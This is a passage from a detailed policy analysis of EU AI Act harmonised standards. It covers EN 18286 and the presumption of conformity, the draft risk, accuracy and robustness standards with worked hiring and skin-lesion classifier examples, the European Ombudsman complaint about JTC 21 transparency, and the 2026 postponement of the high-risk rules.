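| (e) Standards and other technical specifications | 4.4.3 | Showing that the chosen methods satisfy Section 2 |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 | Using suitable data and examining it for bias (Article 10) |
| (g) Risk management | 8.1 | Reducing the system's risks to an acceptable level (Article 9) |
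| (h) Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Collecting and analysing data on the system in use (Article 72) |
| (i) Serious incidents | 9.5 | Reporting each incident in time (Article 73) |
| (j) Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 | Answering an authority's requests (Article 21) |
| (k) Record-keeping | 4.5 | Keeping the required documents and logs (Articles 18 and 19) |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | None specific |
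| (m) Accountability of management and staff | 5.3 | None specific |

The same division applies to technical documentation under Article 11. A clause on product documentation can require a provider to draw up the file before sale and keep it up to date, as Article 11(1) does, but it cannot supply the contents, such as the description of the training data or the test results, because these differ for every system. Some clauses in the draft also go beyond Article 17, such as one on environmental sustainability, which is not on the list in Article 17(1). A clause with no matching legal requirement cannot give a presumption of conformity.

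EN 18286 requires the provider to organise work on human oversight and cybersecurity, but the technical content has to come from other standards or from the provider. The enquiry draft lists both among the requirements for which the provider must choose a method. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the approval mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, which can make the standard's coverage seem broader than it is.

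CEN's form for Annex ZA also warns that the presumption lasts only as long as the reference remains in the Official Journal, so users should check the current list often. It adds that other EU legislation may apply to the same product. For example, a company that fully follows EN 18286 still has to comply with data protection law.

### Whether the presumption extends to Article 17

Article 17, the main subject of EN 18286, lies outside Section 2, the only part of Chapter III that Article 40(1) names. Article 11 is in Section 2, so any part of the standard that covers it avoids this problem.

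The wording of the Act favours a narrow reading. Section 2 contains "requirements" for high-risk systems, whereas Section 3 contains "obligations" of providers and others. Article 40(1) mentions obligations, but only those for general-purpose models in Chapter V, and the legislators could easily have added the provider obligations of Section 3. The Act also attaches the presumption to AI systems that conform to a standard, and software cannot conform to a clause about staff competence.

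The Commission's documents also support that reading. Its final standardisation request, like an earlier draft, linked the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, so the limit was probably not a mistake. The title of Annex ZA in the enquiry draft of EN 18286 refers to the "essential requirements" of the Act, which the draft elsewhere defines as the requirements in Section 2. By that definition, the annex would leave out the article for which JTC 21 wrote the standard.

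The argument for a wider reading is based on purpose. The Commission requested a standard on Article 17, assessed it against the legal requirements it aims to cover and cited it. This citation would have very little legal effect if the presumption stopped at Section 2, and EU courts tend to avoid interpretations that make a measure useless. However, the Commission cannot use an implementing decision to extend an act of Parliament and the Council. The 2026 amendment is better evidence for the wider reading, because the legislators themselves linked the presumption to both sections when they described the standards they wanted.

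People close to the standard have been cautious about its legal effect. Smith wrote during the enquiry that citation would "hopefully" confer a presumption of conformity with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard will give companies a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with that article, but does not use the word "presumption".

The text favours the narrow reading, but authorities will probably follow the wider one. A national authority has little reason to reject a quality management system built on a standard that the Commission has checked and cited. In a dispute, the authority would have to show that the provider's procedures fall short of Article 17 under the wider reading, while under the narrow reading the provider would have to show that they are adequate, though it could still use the standard as evidence.

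Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, unless the legislators amend Article 40(1). A national court could refer the question to the Court during such a dispute. Tretow (2026) argues for broader judicial control of standards in general. In his view, the Commission must intervene when there are strong signs that a standard is unlawful, and the Court should be able to review the Commission's decision in full.

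### Applying the standard to a CV-screening system

Suppose a company develops software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. This is a high-risk use under point 4 of Annex III, so the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, by internal control. It applies every clause of EN 18286 and plans to sell the software after the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

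On the wider reading of Article 40(1), a market surveillance authority must start by assuming that the company's quality management system satisfies Article 17. The company has to show that it applied the standard, but it need not prove separately that each procedure meets the Act's requirements. On the narrow reading, the company benefits from this presumption only for any part of Section 2 that Annex ZA covers.

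Neither reading gives the company a presumption that its rankings are accurate or fair. For internal control, it must check its technical documentation against the requirements of Section 2 and confirm that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. If no other standard has been cited by then, it must justify its own methods throughout. It must examine whether past hiring decisions in its training data favoured some groups, choose accuracy metrics and state the results in the instructions for use. It must also design the software so that a recruiter can disregard a ranking. EN 18286 requires orderly procedures for this work, but the company decides what error rate to accept and must defend that decision.

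An authority could challenge the company in several ways:

- **It did not follow the standard.** If the company's procedure calls for a new test after every model update and its records show three updates without one, the authority can dispute that the company conforms to EN 18286 at all. It does not then need to rebut a presumption.
- **The system fails Section 2.** The authority might find that the software ranks applicants with career breaks lower for no relevant reason. Good procedures are no defence to that finding, though they may help the company find the cause.
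- **The procedures do not work.** The company may have followed each clause while complaints from rejected applicants never reached its engineers. The authority could use this to rebut the presumption for Article 17, but it would probably need extensive access to the company's records.

The enquiry draft also defined "substantial modification" more broadly than the Act does. Under the Act, a change made after sale is a substantial modification, and requires a new conformity assessment, if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with Section 2. The draft replaced compliance with Section 2 with compliance with all applicable regulatory requirements. Because a standard cannot change what the Act requires, a company using the draft's definition might repeat its assessment more often than it legally has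 to.

### A restricted citation: the EN 18031 cybersecurity standards

In January 2025, the Commission restricted the citation of EN 18031, a series of three cybersecurity standards under the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU law on products that use radio signals, such as phones and wireless toys. Part 1 covers harm to networks, Part 2 covers personal data and privacy, and Part 3 covers fraud.

The timing resembles that of the AI Act. The cybersecurity requirements were due to apply from August 2024, but the standards were late and the Commission postponed the date to August 2025. Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138 then cited all three parts, which gave manufacturers about six months to apply them. Providers of Annex III systems will have had almost fourteen months to apply EN 18286, but it covers only quality management.

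The Commission attached four restrictions:

- **Optional passwords (all three parts).** Two clauses allowed a product whose user could choose not to set a password. A manufacturer that offers this choice gets no presumption of conformity with the relevant cybersecurity requirement.
- **Explanatory text (all three parts).** The sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption, so a manufacturer cannot rely on them as if they were requirements.
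- **Parental control (Part 2).** For toys and childcare equipment, some of the permitted methods of access control might not let a parent or guardian control access. The presumption does not apply where that control is missing.
- **Software updates (Part 3).** The standard accepted several methods of securing updates, such as digital signatures or access controls. The Commission considered that none of these was sufficient by itself for equipment that handles money or other financial assets, and it withheld the presumption for the relevant assessment criteria.

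Under the Radio Equipment Directive, a manufacturer can assess its own compliance with these cybersecurity requirements only if it fully applies cited harmonised standards. Because of the restrictions, a connected camera that lets its owner skip the password needs assessment by a notified body, while a similar camera that requires a password may not need one.

The Commission could correct EN 18031 in this way because some of its weaknesses were identifiable design choices. The password clause, for example, explicitly permits an unprotected product, so the Commission could exclude that option. A weakness in a quality management standard is harder to isolate, because the same clause can lead to careful testing in one company and well-kept but useless documentation in another. The Commission could exclude such a clause, but it could not use a restriction to add the missing test.

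## The unfinished standards on risk management, accuracy and robustness

EN 18286 lacks technical tests, so these have to come from other standards, mainly those on risk management, accuracy and robustness. All three were unfinished in late 2026. The AI Act sets no compliance thresholds for these subjects, and the standards will probably not set any either. The risk management draft lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable, and the accuracy and robustness standards seem likely to take the same approach.

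### What Articles 9 and 15 require

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the life of the system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and inform the organisations that will use the system. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not explain what makes a risk acceptable.

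Article 9 also requires providers to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. The legislators therefore expected testing to use numerical criteria, but left each provider to choose them.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life. An engineer cannot test whether a system meets this accuracy requirement without knowing which errors to count, which cases to test and how many errors to allow. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

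Robustness is harder to define. Machine-learning researchers use the word for a system's resistance to both accidental changes, such as a blurred photograph, and deliberate ones, such as pixels that an attacker has altered to fool it. Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness, but inputs designed to deceive a model under cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to relate the Act's terminology to machine-learning research.

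### Risk to an organisation and risk to people

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation applying it starts from its own objectives. The AI Act instead uses the definition from product-safety law, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

The two concepts can give opposite results. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of qualified applicants, but few of them will ever find out. The risk to the applicants is large, but the risk to the company's objectives may be small because it is unlikely to face lawsuits or lose customers. Under ISO 31000, a company can choose whether to make the protection of applicants one of its objectives, whereas the Act makes this protection compulsory.

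*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ISO/IEC 42001, which covers risk to the organisation, while the European quality management standard covers risk to people outside it. The paper argues that adding an annex would not be enough to bridge this difference.

In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, one on risk management and one on trustworthiness, which then included accuracy and robustness. ETUC reported that the reason was the "specificities of the European context". The conflict over the concept of risk explains the decision on risk management well. The European context is a less convincing reason for accuracy, since an error rate means the same thing in Europe as elsewhere, but the trustworthiness project also covered human oversight and transparency, on which the Act has its own detailed rules.

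Agreement did not come immediately, and working group 2 set up three subgroups, on terminology, risk acceptability and integration with existing risk management frameworks. By then JTC 21 had adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, as a European standard, but it still wrote prEN 18228 from scratch.

The enquiry draft that CEN issued in May 2026 adopts the product-safety concept. Its scope expressly excludes managing risks to organisations. The draft takes definitions from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and refers to ISO 31000 only in an informative annex.

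### What the Joint Research Centre asked for

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had argued for this concept of risk two years earlier. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from 2024 that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, describes six characteristics that the standards should have:

- They address risks to individuals, where existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations.
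- They deal with AI products over their whole life, as well as with the companies that make them.
- They contain clear and sufficiently prescriptive requirements.
- They apply across sectors and types of system as far as possible.
- They reflect the state of the art, including high-risk systems built on general-purpose models.
- They fit together and take account of trade-offs between requirements.

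Standards that apply across sectors are difficult to make prescriptive. The JRC warned that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and that a large number of abstract requirements would be counterproductive. But it also accepted that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy and robustness metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to define in full detail how to measure them.

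The JRC proposed that a standard set criteria for how providers select metrics and thresholds, and require them to demonstrate that their selection is appropriate and effective. For risk management, it wanted testing to show that the provider's safeguards work, but did not expect the standard to prescribe particular safeguards for every system.

### What is public about the drafts

The enquiry draft of prEN 18228 follows this approach. Its clauses set out a process in roughly this order:

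1. The provider adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable and uses it to set criteria.
2. It identifies hazards from the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and characteristics.
3. It estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria.
4. It tests the system according to a written plan, which can include tests in real-world conditions.
5. It applies control measures in a fixed order of priority, verifies them and evaluates the risk that remains.
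6. It judges the overall remaining risk, then collects information after sale and acts on it.

According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider must also consider the system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying characteristics related to risk. This matters for AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions without approval for each one.

The draft requires the acceptability criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 likewise leaves medical device manufacturers to set these levels themselves. Manufacturers can often compare a new device with older ones that doctors have used for years, while a provider of a new kind of AI system may have no such record.

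Criteria based on probability and severity are also hard to apply to fundamental rights. A hiring tool that rejects applicants because they are pregnant discriminates unlawfully even if it does so rarely. Annex C of the draft discusses acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative.

Unlike EN 18286, prEN 18228 depends on another unfinished document, prEN 18229-1, which it cites as a normative reference. It uses that document's old title, which includes transparency and human oversight, so the reference will need correcting. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), accepted comments on prEN 18228 until 9 July, while the German comment period for CEN's draft ran until 11 November.

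Much less is known about the accuracy and robustness standards. Neither has a recorded public enquiry, and JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential. According to CEN's project entries, accuracy became a separate project, Part 4 of the trustworthiness framework, on 4 August 2026, and robustness has been Part 5 since the same date. The entries do not show how much the drafters have kept of the earlier combined draft, which covered performance metrics, testing frameworks and resistance to attack, according to Nannini and colleagues.

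JTC 21's internal dashboard of August 2024, which ETUC published, shows some of the drafters' difficulties. Working group 4 had considered a separate standard on defining accuracy thresholds, but decided to cover the subject in the trustworthiness framework. It still needed to agree with the Commission and the JRC on how much detail to include. According to the dashboard, little material on robustness was available beyond an existing ISO/IEC overview, because the subject was at the frontier of research.

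The ISO/IEC series has since gained a Part 3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, which gives statistical methods for these assessments. Its final ballot was due to close in April 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the harmonised standards arrive. The guide refers readers to the earlier combined draft on accuracy and robustness.

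### Why robustness depends on context

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that general standards cannot deal adequately with robustness, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A tester has to specify which aspect of performance must remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

Which aspect of performance matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A video filter for children should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector if it catches most shoplifters. The changes a system must withstand also depend on its use. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues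 say the right tests depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

They illustrate this with two published studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a classifier for kidney cancer in tissue slides. They altered the images with six methods of attack, each at three strengths, and measured how often the attacks succeeded. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen. They tested it on other images from that hospital and on a US dataset to see whether it would still work on a different population.

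Each study compared how well its model separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change. But the kidney tests couldn't be used to judge whether the X-ray model works in another country. The deliberate attacks on the kidney model would also fall under cybersecurity, which the AI Act treats as a separate subject.

Tamponi and colleagues think it hardly feasible to write standards that are both general and precise, as the JRC wants. They note that the Commission's first standardisation request asked for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them. They propose a layered alternative in which a general standard would define shared terms, principles and minimum evidence, and standards for particular domains would turn these into measurable criteria. Each domain would have a catalogue of likely disturbances, with their causes and possible remedies.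 The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions.

The argument for domain standards is strong, because the two medical studies show how much the right test can vary even within one field. The repository is a weaker answer to the problem of outdated standards, because its new entries would be informative rather than normative, and following them would give no presumption of conformity. A cautious provider might keep using an older method from a cited standard even after the repository listed a better one. The proposal would also add many documents to the work of a committee that has struggled to finish the general standards.

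### A worked example: classifying skin lesions

Suppose a company develops medical software that classifies photographs of moles as suspicious or harmless. It tests two versions on 10,000 photographs, 200 of which show melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

Version A finds 190 of the melanomas and wrongly flags 1,960 harmless moles. Version B finds 170 and wrongly flags 784. If accuracy means the share of correct answers, version A scores 80.3% and version B 91.9%. A program that called every mole harmless would score 98% but find no melanomas.

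A horizontal standard, which applies to all sectors, could prevent this mistake by requiring the company to report missed cases and false alarms separately whenever one outcome is rare. But it could not specify whether finding 20 more melanomas is worth 1,176 more false alarms, because that depends on matters such as whether a dermatologist reviews each result and how many unnecessary biopsies would follow.

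The test data raise a similar problem. Suppose 20 of the 200 melanomas are on dark skin, and version A finds 16 of those and 174 of the other 180. Its detection rate, or sensitivity, is 95% overall but 80% on dark skin. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from about 58% to 92%, so the company cannot tell how serious the problem is. A horizontal standard could require results for each relevant group, a statement of uncertainty and enough cases to support the conclusion. The company would still have to find out which groups matter for its product.

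| Choice | What a horizontal standard can fix | What remains for the provider or a sector standard |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Separate figures for missed cases and false alarms; written reasons for the main metric | How many false alarms one additional detected melanoma is worth |
| Test data | No overlap with training data; results by group; confidence intervals | Which clinics, cameras, skin tones and types of lesion represent the intended use |
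| Perturbations | A documented search for likely disturbances; results before and after each one | Which disturbances to test, such as blur, poor light, hair or a new camera, and at what strength |
| Threshold | A limit set before the test, with reasons; a rule for dealing with uncertainty | The minimum sensitivity, the maximum rate of false alarms and the permitted drop under disturbance |

Suppose the company decides in advance that sensitivity must be at least 90% and that blur may reduce it by no more than three percentage points. Version A passes the first test, since the lower end of its confidence interval is about 91%. It fails the second because it finds only 180 melanomas on blurred photographs, a drop of five points. A competitor that had allowed a drop of six points could sell the same software, and both companies could have followed every procedural requirement in the table.

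### Numerical thresholds and process requirements

This result is the best argument for putting numbers in standards. A provider that sets its own threshold has a commercial interest in a lenient one, and an authority that disagrees has to challenge the provider's professional judgement. With a fixed number and a fixed test, the authority can repeat the measurement. Customers can compare products, and a small company does not need its own experts to work out what is good enough. Numbers would also fit the Commission's criterion that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

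The main objection to a common threshold is that no single number suits every use. Bisconti and Galisai note that a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A common threshold would have to be lenient enough for the least demanding use, so it would give a presumption of conformity to dangerous products elsewhere. A threshold can also become too lenient as technology improves, and a standard takes years to revise.

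Process requirements avoid these problems because the provider has to look for the hazards of its own system and justify its own limits. They also work when nobody knows the right threshold. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could then require a staged release, in which the provider gradually exposes more people to the system and monitors it for harm. The weakness is that a provider can document a bad decision well, as the competitor with the six-point limit could.

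Bisconti and Galisai would combine the two approaches by having horizontal standards define families of tests and sector profiles add the numerical limits. A profile for clinical software, for example, could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases the software correctly clears) for a given frequency of disease. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits. This division seems the most sensible, and EU rules for blood-screening tests show that numerical limits are workable when the purpose is narrow.

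Their view is also a clue to what the unpublished drafts contain, because the 2024 dashboard lists Bisconti as editor of the trustworthiness framework. If he and the JRC have prevailed, the accuracy standard will regulate how providers choose a threshold but will not set one.

The sector profiles are mostly missing. JTC 21 is working on evaluation standards for image and language systems, but these are organised by technology rather than use, so the same image standard could apply to a mole classifier and a face-recognition camera. ETUC reported in February 2026 that ISO and IEC were voting on a new project about bias in AI used by healthcare organisations, but only as an international document. Without a European profile for diagnostic software, a notified body assessing the mole classifier would have to decide for itself whether a six-point drop is acceptable.

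## The Ombudsman complaint about how the AI standards are written

JTC 21 drafts standards in confidence and does not publish who employs its experts. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration by the Commission, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

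### From questions to an inquiry

The dispute began in December 2024, when Corporate Europe Observatory sent the Commission questions for a report on AI standardisation. The group asked whether leaving fundamental rights to private stakeholders was risky, since harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety. The European Commission (2025) replied on 8 January that fundamental rights "might appear as a new challenge". It pointed out that its standardisation request referred to inclusiveness and the need for expertise in fundamental rights.

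On 12 May 2025 the group sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must follow the EU's rule-of-law principles. The same day it requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of working group 2, which writes the risk and quality management standards, among others. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered. In August the Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes "directly" and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

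This answer was narrower than it looked, because five officials in one AI Office unit had access to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' online platform, as the European Commission later told the Ombudsman. Officials had also reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. They could apparently read much of the committee's material without the Commission holding copies that the public could request. The answer on affiliations seems accurate, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to review its answer.

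The complaint made four demands, modelled partly on the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- Consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The minutes and working documents of committees and working groups should be public.
- The Commission should improve the balance of interests in standard-setting.

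The European Ombudsman opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. She also asked to inspect the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members and the results of any interim reviews of the drafts.

The letter objected to the Commission's January statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". This seemed hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also mentioned its power to review standards and decide whether to endorse them. It now accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting.

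### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory studied JTC 21's membership and claims in its complaint that large technology companies are overrepresented. CEN and CENELEC did not disclose the participants, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a repost of a Euronews story. Without that disclosure, researchers have to reconstruct the membership from what participants reveal about themselves. This method may miss people and cannot reliably show which clients a consultant represents.

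In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, but it told the Ombudsman that, according to the questionnaire results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It did not say how many experts had answered, and the results are on the standards bodies' platform, which outsiders cannot open.

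The two claims are compatible. Large companies can be overrepresented without forming a majority, and industry's share depends on how one counts consultants. Suppose a committee of 100 experts has 45 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 40 people from universities, public authorities and civil society. Industry has 45% of the experts if the consultants count as independents, and 60% if they count as industry because companies pay them. Choosing between these figures requires knowing who the consultants' clients are.

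The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. A company can pay an employee to attend every drafting meeting, while a volunteer from a small charity may manage one a month. ETUC reported that the questionnaire also covered members' time commitments, experience in standardisation, and familiarity with the AI Act and fundamental rights. Publishing those answers would reveal more about who has influence than the overall split does.

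The Commission defends a central role for industry. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes engineering knowledge, and companies will be the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to have many company experts on the committee, especially since Commission officials consider it short of technical expertise, but they don't justify concealing which companies the experts work for.

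### What JTC 21 keeps confidential

Under the internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should not leave the bodies that take part in the work. Under a code of conduct, participants who use meeting information that is not in the official minutes must not reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants without consent.

The Commission gave data protection and copyright as reasons for not sharing the minutes and the list of participants. It added in its reply to the Ombudsman that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

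These reasons are much stronger for some documents than for others. Free access to a nearly final draft could reduce sales of the standard, because the draft can substitute for it. A list of employers could not reduce sales, and leaving out personal names would avoid most of the data protection problem. Minutes are a harder case because they may reproduce parts of a draft, and experts might compromise less readily if competitors and journalists could read everything they said.

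Case law does not settle the question. The *Public.Resource.Org* judgment of 2024 gives the public access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In the Commission's view, this excludes uncited standards. On that view, anyone should now be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission, but not the risk management draft or the minutes of the group that wrote it. The Ombudsman wrote to the Commission again in April 2026. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

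CEN and CENELEC say they have gone beyond their usual practice for the AI standards, citing JTC 21's website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which had about 500 subscribers. The newsletter reports the stage and expected dates of each draft and sometimes the reasons for a delay. It does not record which participants argued for which wording, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether one company or sector had shaped a clause.

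### Private committees and fundamental rights

The public has more reason to know how the AI standards are written than how a committee chose the dimensions of a bolt, because writing them also involves choices about people's rights. The Ombudsman accepted this point when she opened the inquiry, saying that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. In the Euronews story, Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, calls the delegation of such decisions to a private body "deeply problematic".

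The draft on bias contains such a choice. ETUC said in December 2025 that it covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", a deployer being an organisation that uses the system. That wording does not exclude other kinds of bias. But if the final standard concentrated on bias that companies do not want, an employer could accept a difference between men and women in its hiring tool's results, and the standard might not require anyone to correct it. Under the risk management draft, the provider likewise decides how much risk is acceptable. In both cases, the committee's wording affects how much protection people get, even where it sets no limit.

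National standards bodies vote on the standards, so company experts cannot adopt such wording alone. This addresses the fear that a few large firms could write their own rules and put them into force. It does less to address the complaint about influence, because the national bodies mostly vote on a text the working groups have already negotiated. An employee of an American technology company who joined through the German body would appear on the platform only as a German appointee. The national bodies are also standards organisations, not parliaments, so their approval does not give a decision about rights the same democratic basis as legislation.

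Public enquiry lets outsiders read the draft, even if they do not belong to their national standards body. This answers the objection that nobody outside the committee can see a standard before it is final. ETUC warns that some countries close their consultations before the overall deadline, so commenters have to check the national timetable. But the enquiry comes after the drafters have settled the main structure, and commenters do not know who proposed the wording or which alternatives the group rejected. The standards bodies have also decided to let some drafts skip the formal vote, which could postpone changes in response to comments until the next version.

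The EU also pays for representatives of other interests. The Commission's reply gives the average annual grants to four organisations, for all their work on standards and not only for AI:

| Organisation | Interests represented | Average annual EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes working group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in all working groups |
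| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

These organisations have substantive roles in JTC 21, so it is not a closed meeting of industry. A representative of small firms convenes the group responsible for risk management, and other participants include Equinet, Algorithm Audit and the children's rights organisation 5Rights.

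The funding is less balanced than the list of organisations suggests, because the largest grant goes to SBS, which represents businesses, some of which may sell AI. None of the four organisations has a vote on the standards. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation system, published in June 2025, found that the four still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills in standardisation. Even a consumer group that sends an expert to every working group may be unable to match the hours that a large company's staff spend on one draft.

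The strongest reply to the complaint is that a public institution reviews the committee's text before it is cited and gains legal effect. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission has also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting Article 17, so the review can lead to a refusal.

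The review is better suited to technical faults than to questions of value. Under its checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. That should stop a committee from openly deciding how much discrimination the Act allows, but not from leaving the decision to each company. An official can easily see that a test is not reproducible. It is much harder to decide whether a flexible clause on bias protects people well enough, and two officials could reasonably disagree. In CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC calls for a permanent multidisciplinary assessment structure within the Commission and wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for ensuring that standards comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Specialists in equality law would make the review more convincing, though they would still see the text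 only after the committee had made many of its choices.

The Commission refused to apply its expert-group rules to the standards bodies. Under those rules, experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a convincing argument against that rule, but not against requiring disclosure, because an expert can name an employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that private organisations were responsible for their own internal rules.

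### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman accepted most of the Commission's defence. The case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable. The Ombudsman also found that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them, and noted the Commission's work to increase civil society's participation.

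The Ombudsman did not accept that transparency could be left to the standards bodies, and stressed that it is important in all procedures for designing measures that play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's announcement of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions this request in its title but not the finding of no maladministration. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

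The Commission has ways to act on them. It helps to fund CEN and CENELEC, so it could try to make part of the money conditional on publishing experts' affiliations, or it could include that condition in a standardisation request. M/613 already requires the standards bodies to report every six months on how they have helped different stakeholders to participate. If the Commission replaces M/613 when it expires in February 2027, the new request could also require a public list of the organisations behind the experts. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but that would put their role in the AI Act at risk.

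Legislation would be more reliable because it does not need their consent. According to Adach, the proposed standardisation regulation contains new transparency and inclusivity requirements. Parliament and the Council could add a requirement to publish affiliations. Any of these changes would come too late for the drafting of EN 18286, and probably for most of the work on the risk management standard. The standards on bias, accuracy and robustness are less advanced, so disclosure could still show who is shaping them.

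## The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone its high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council accepted a delay but rejected the Commission's plan to link the starting date to the availability of standards and other support. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

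### The proposed link between standards and the starting date

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives two main reasons for the delay: standards, guidance and compliance tools were missing, and member states had been slow to designate supervisory authorities and conformity assessment bodies.

Under the proposal, the Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The high-risk rules would apply to Annex III systems six months later and to Annex I products twelve months later. If the decision came too late or not at all, the rules would apply on the cut-off dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The following examples show how this would have worked:

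| Date of the Commission's decision | Rules apply to Annex III systems | Rules apply to Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (cut-off) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027, or no decision | 2 December 2027 (cut-off) | 2 August 2028 (cut-off) |

The Commission could only have made the rules apply earlier than the cut-off dates, so a decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to Annex III systems, and one after 2 August 2027 would have made no difference at all.

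The proposal did not define "adequate". Its recitals list harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines as measures that might count, so the Commission could apparently have started applying the rules with only guidelines in place. The draft also provided for a single decision covering all the high-risk rules. If standards had been ready for every subject except cybersecurity, the Commission would have had to choose between applying all the rules without a cybersecurity standard and delaying them all.

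### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

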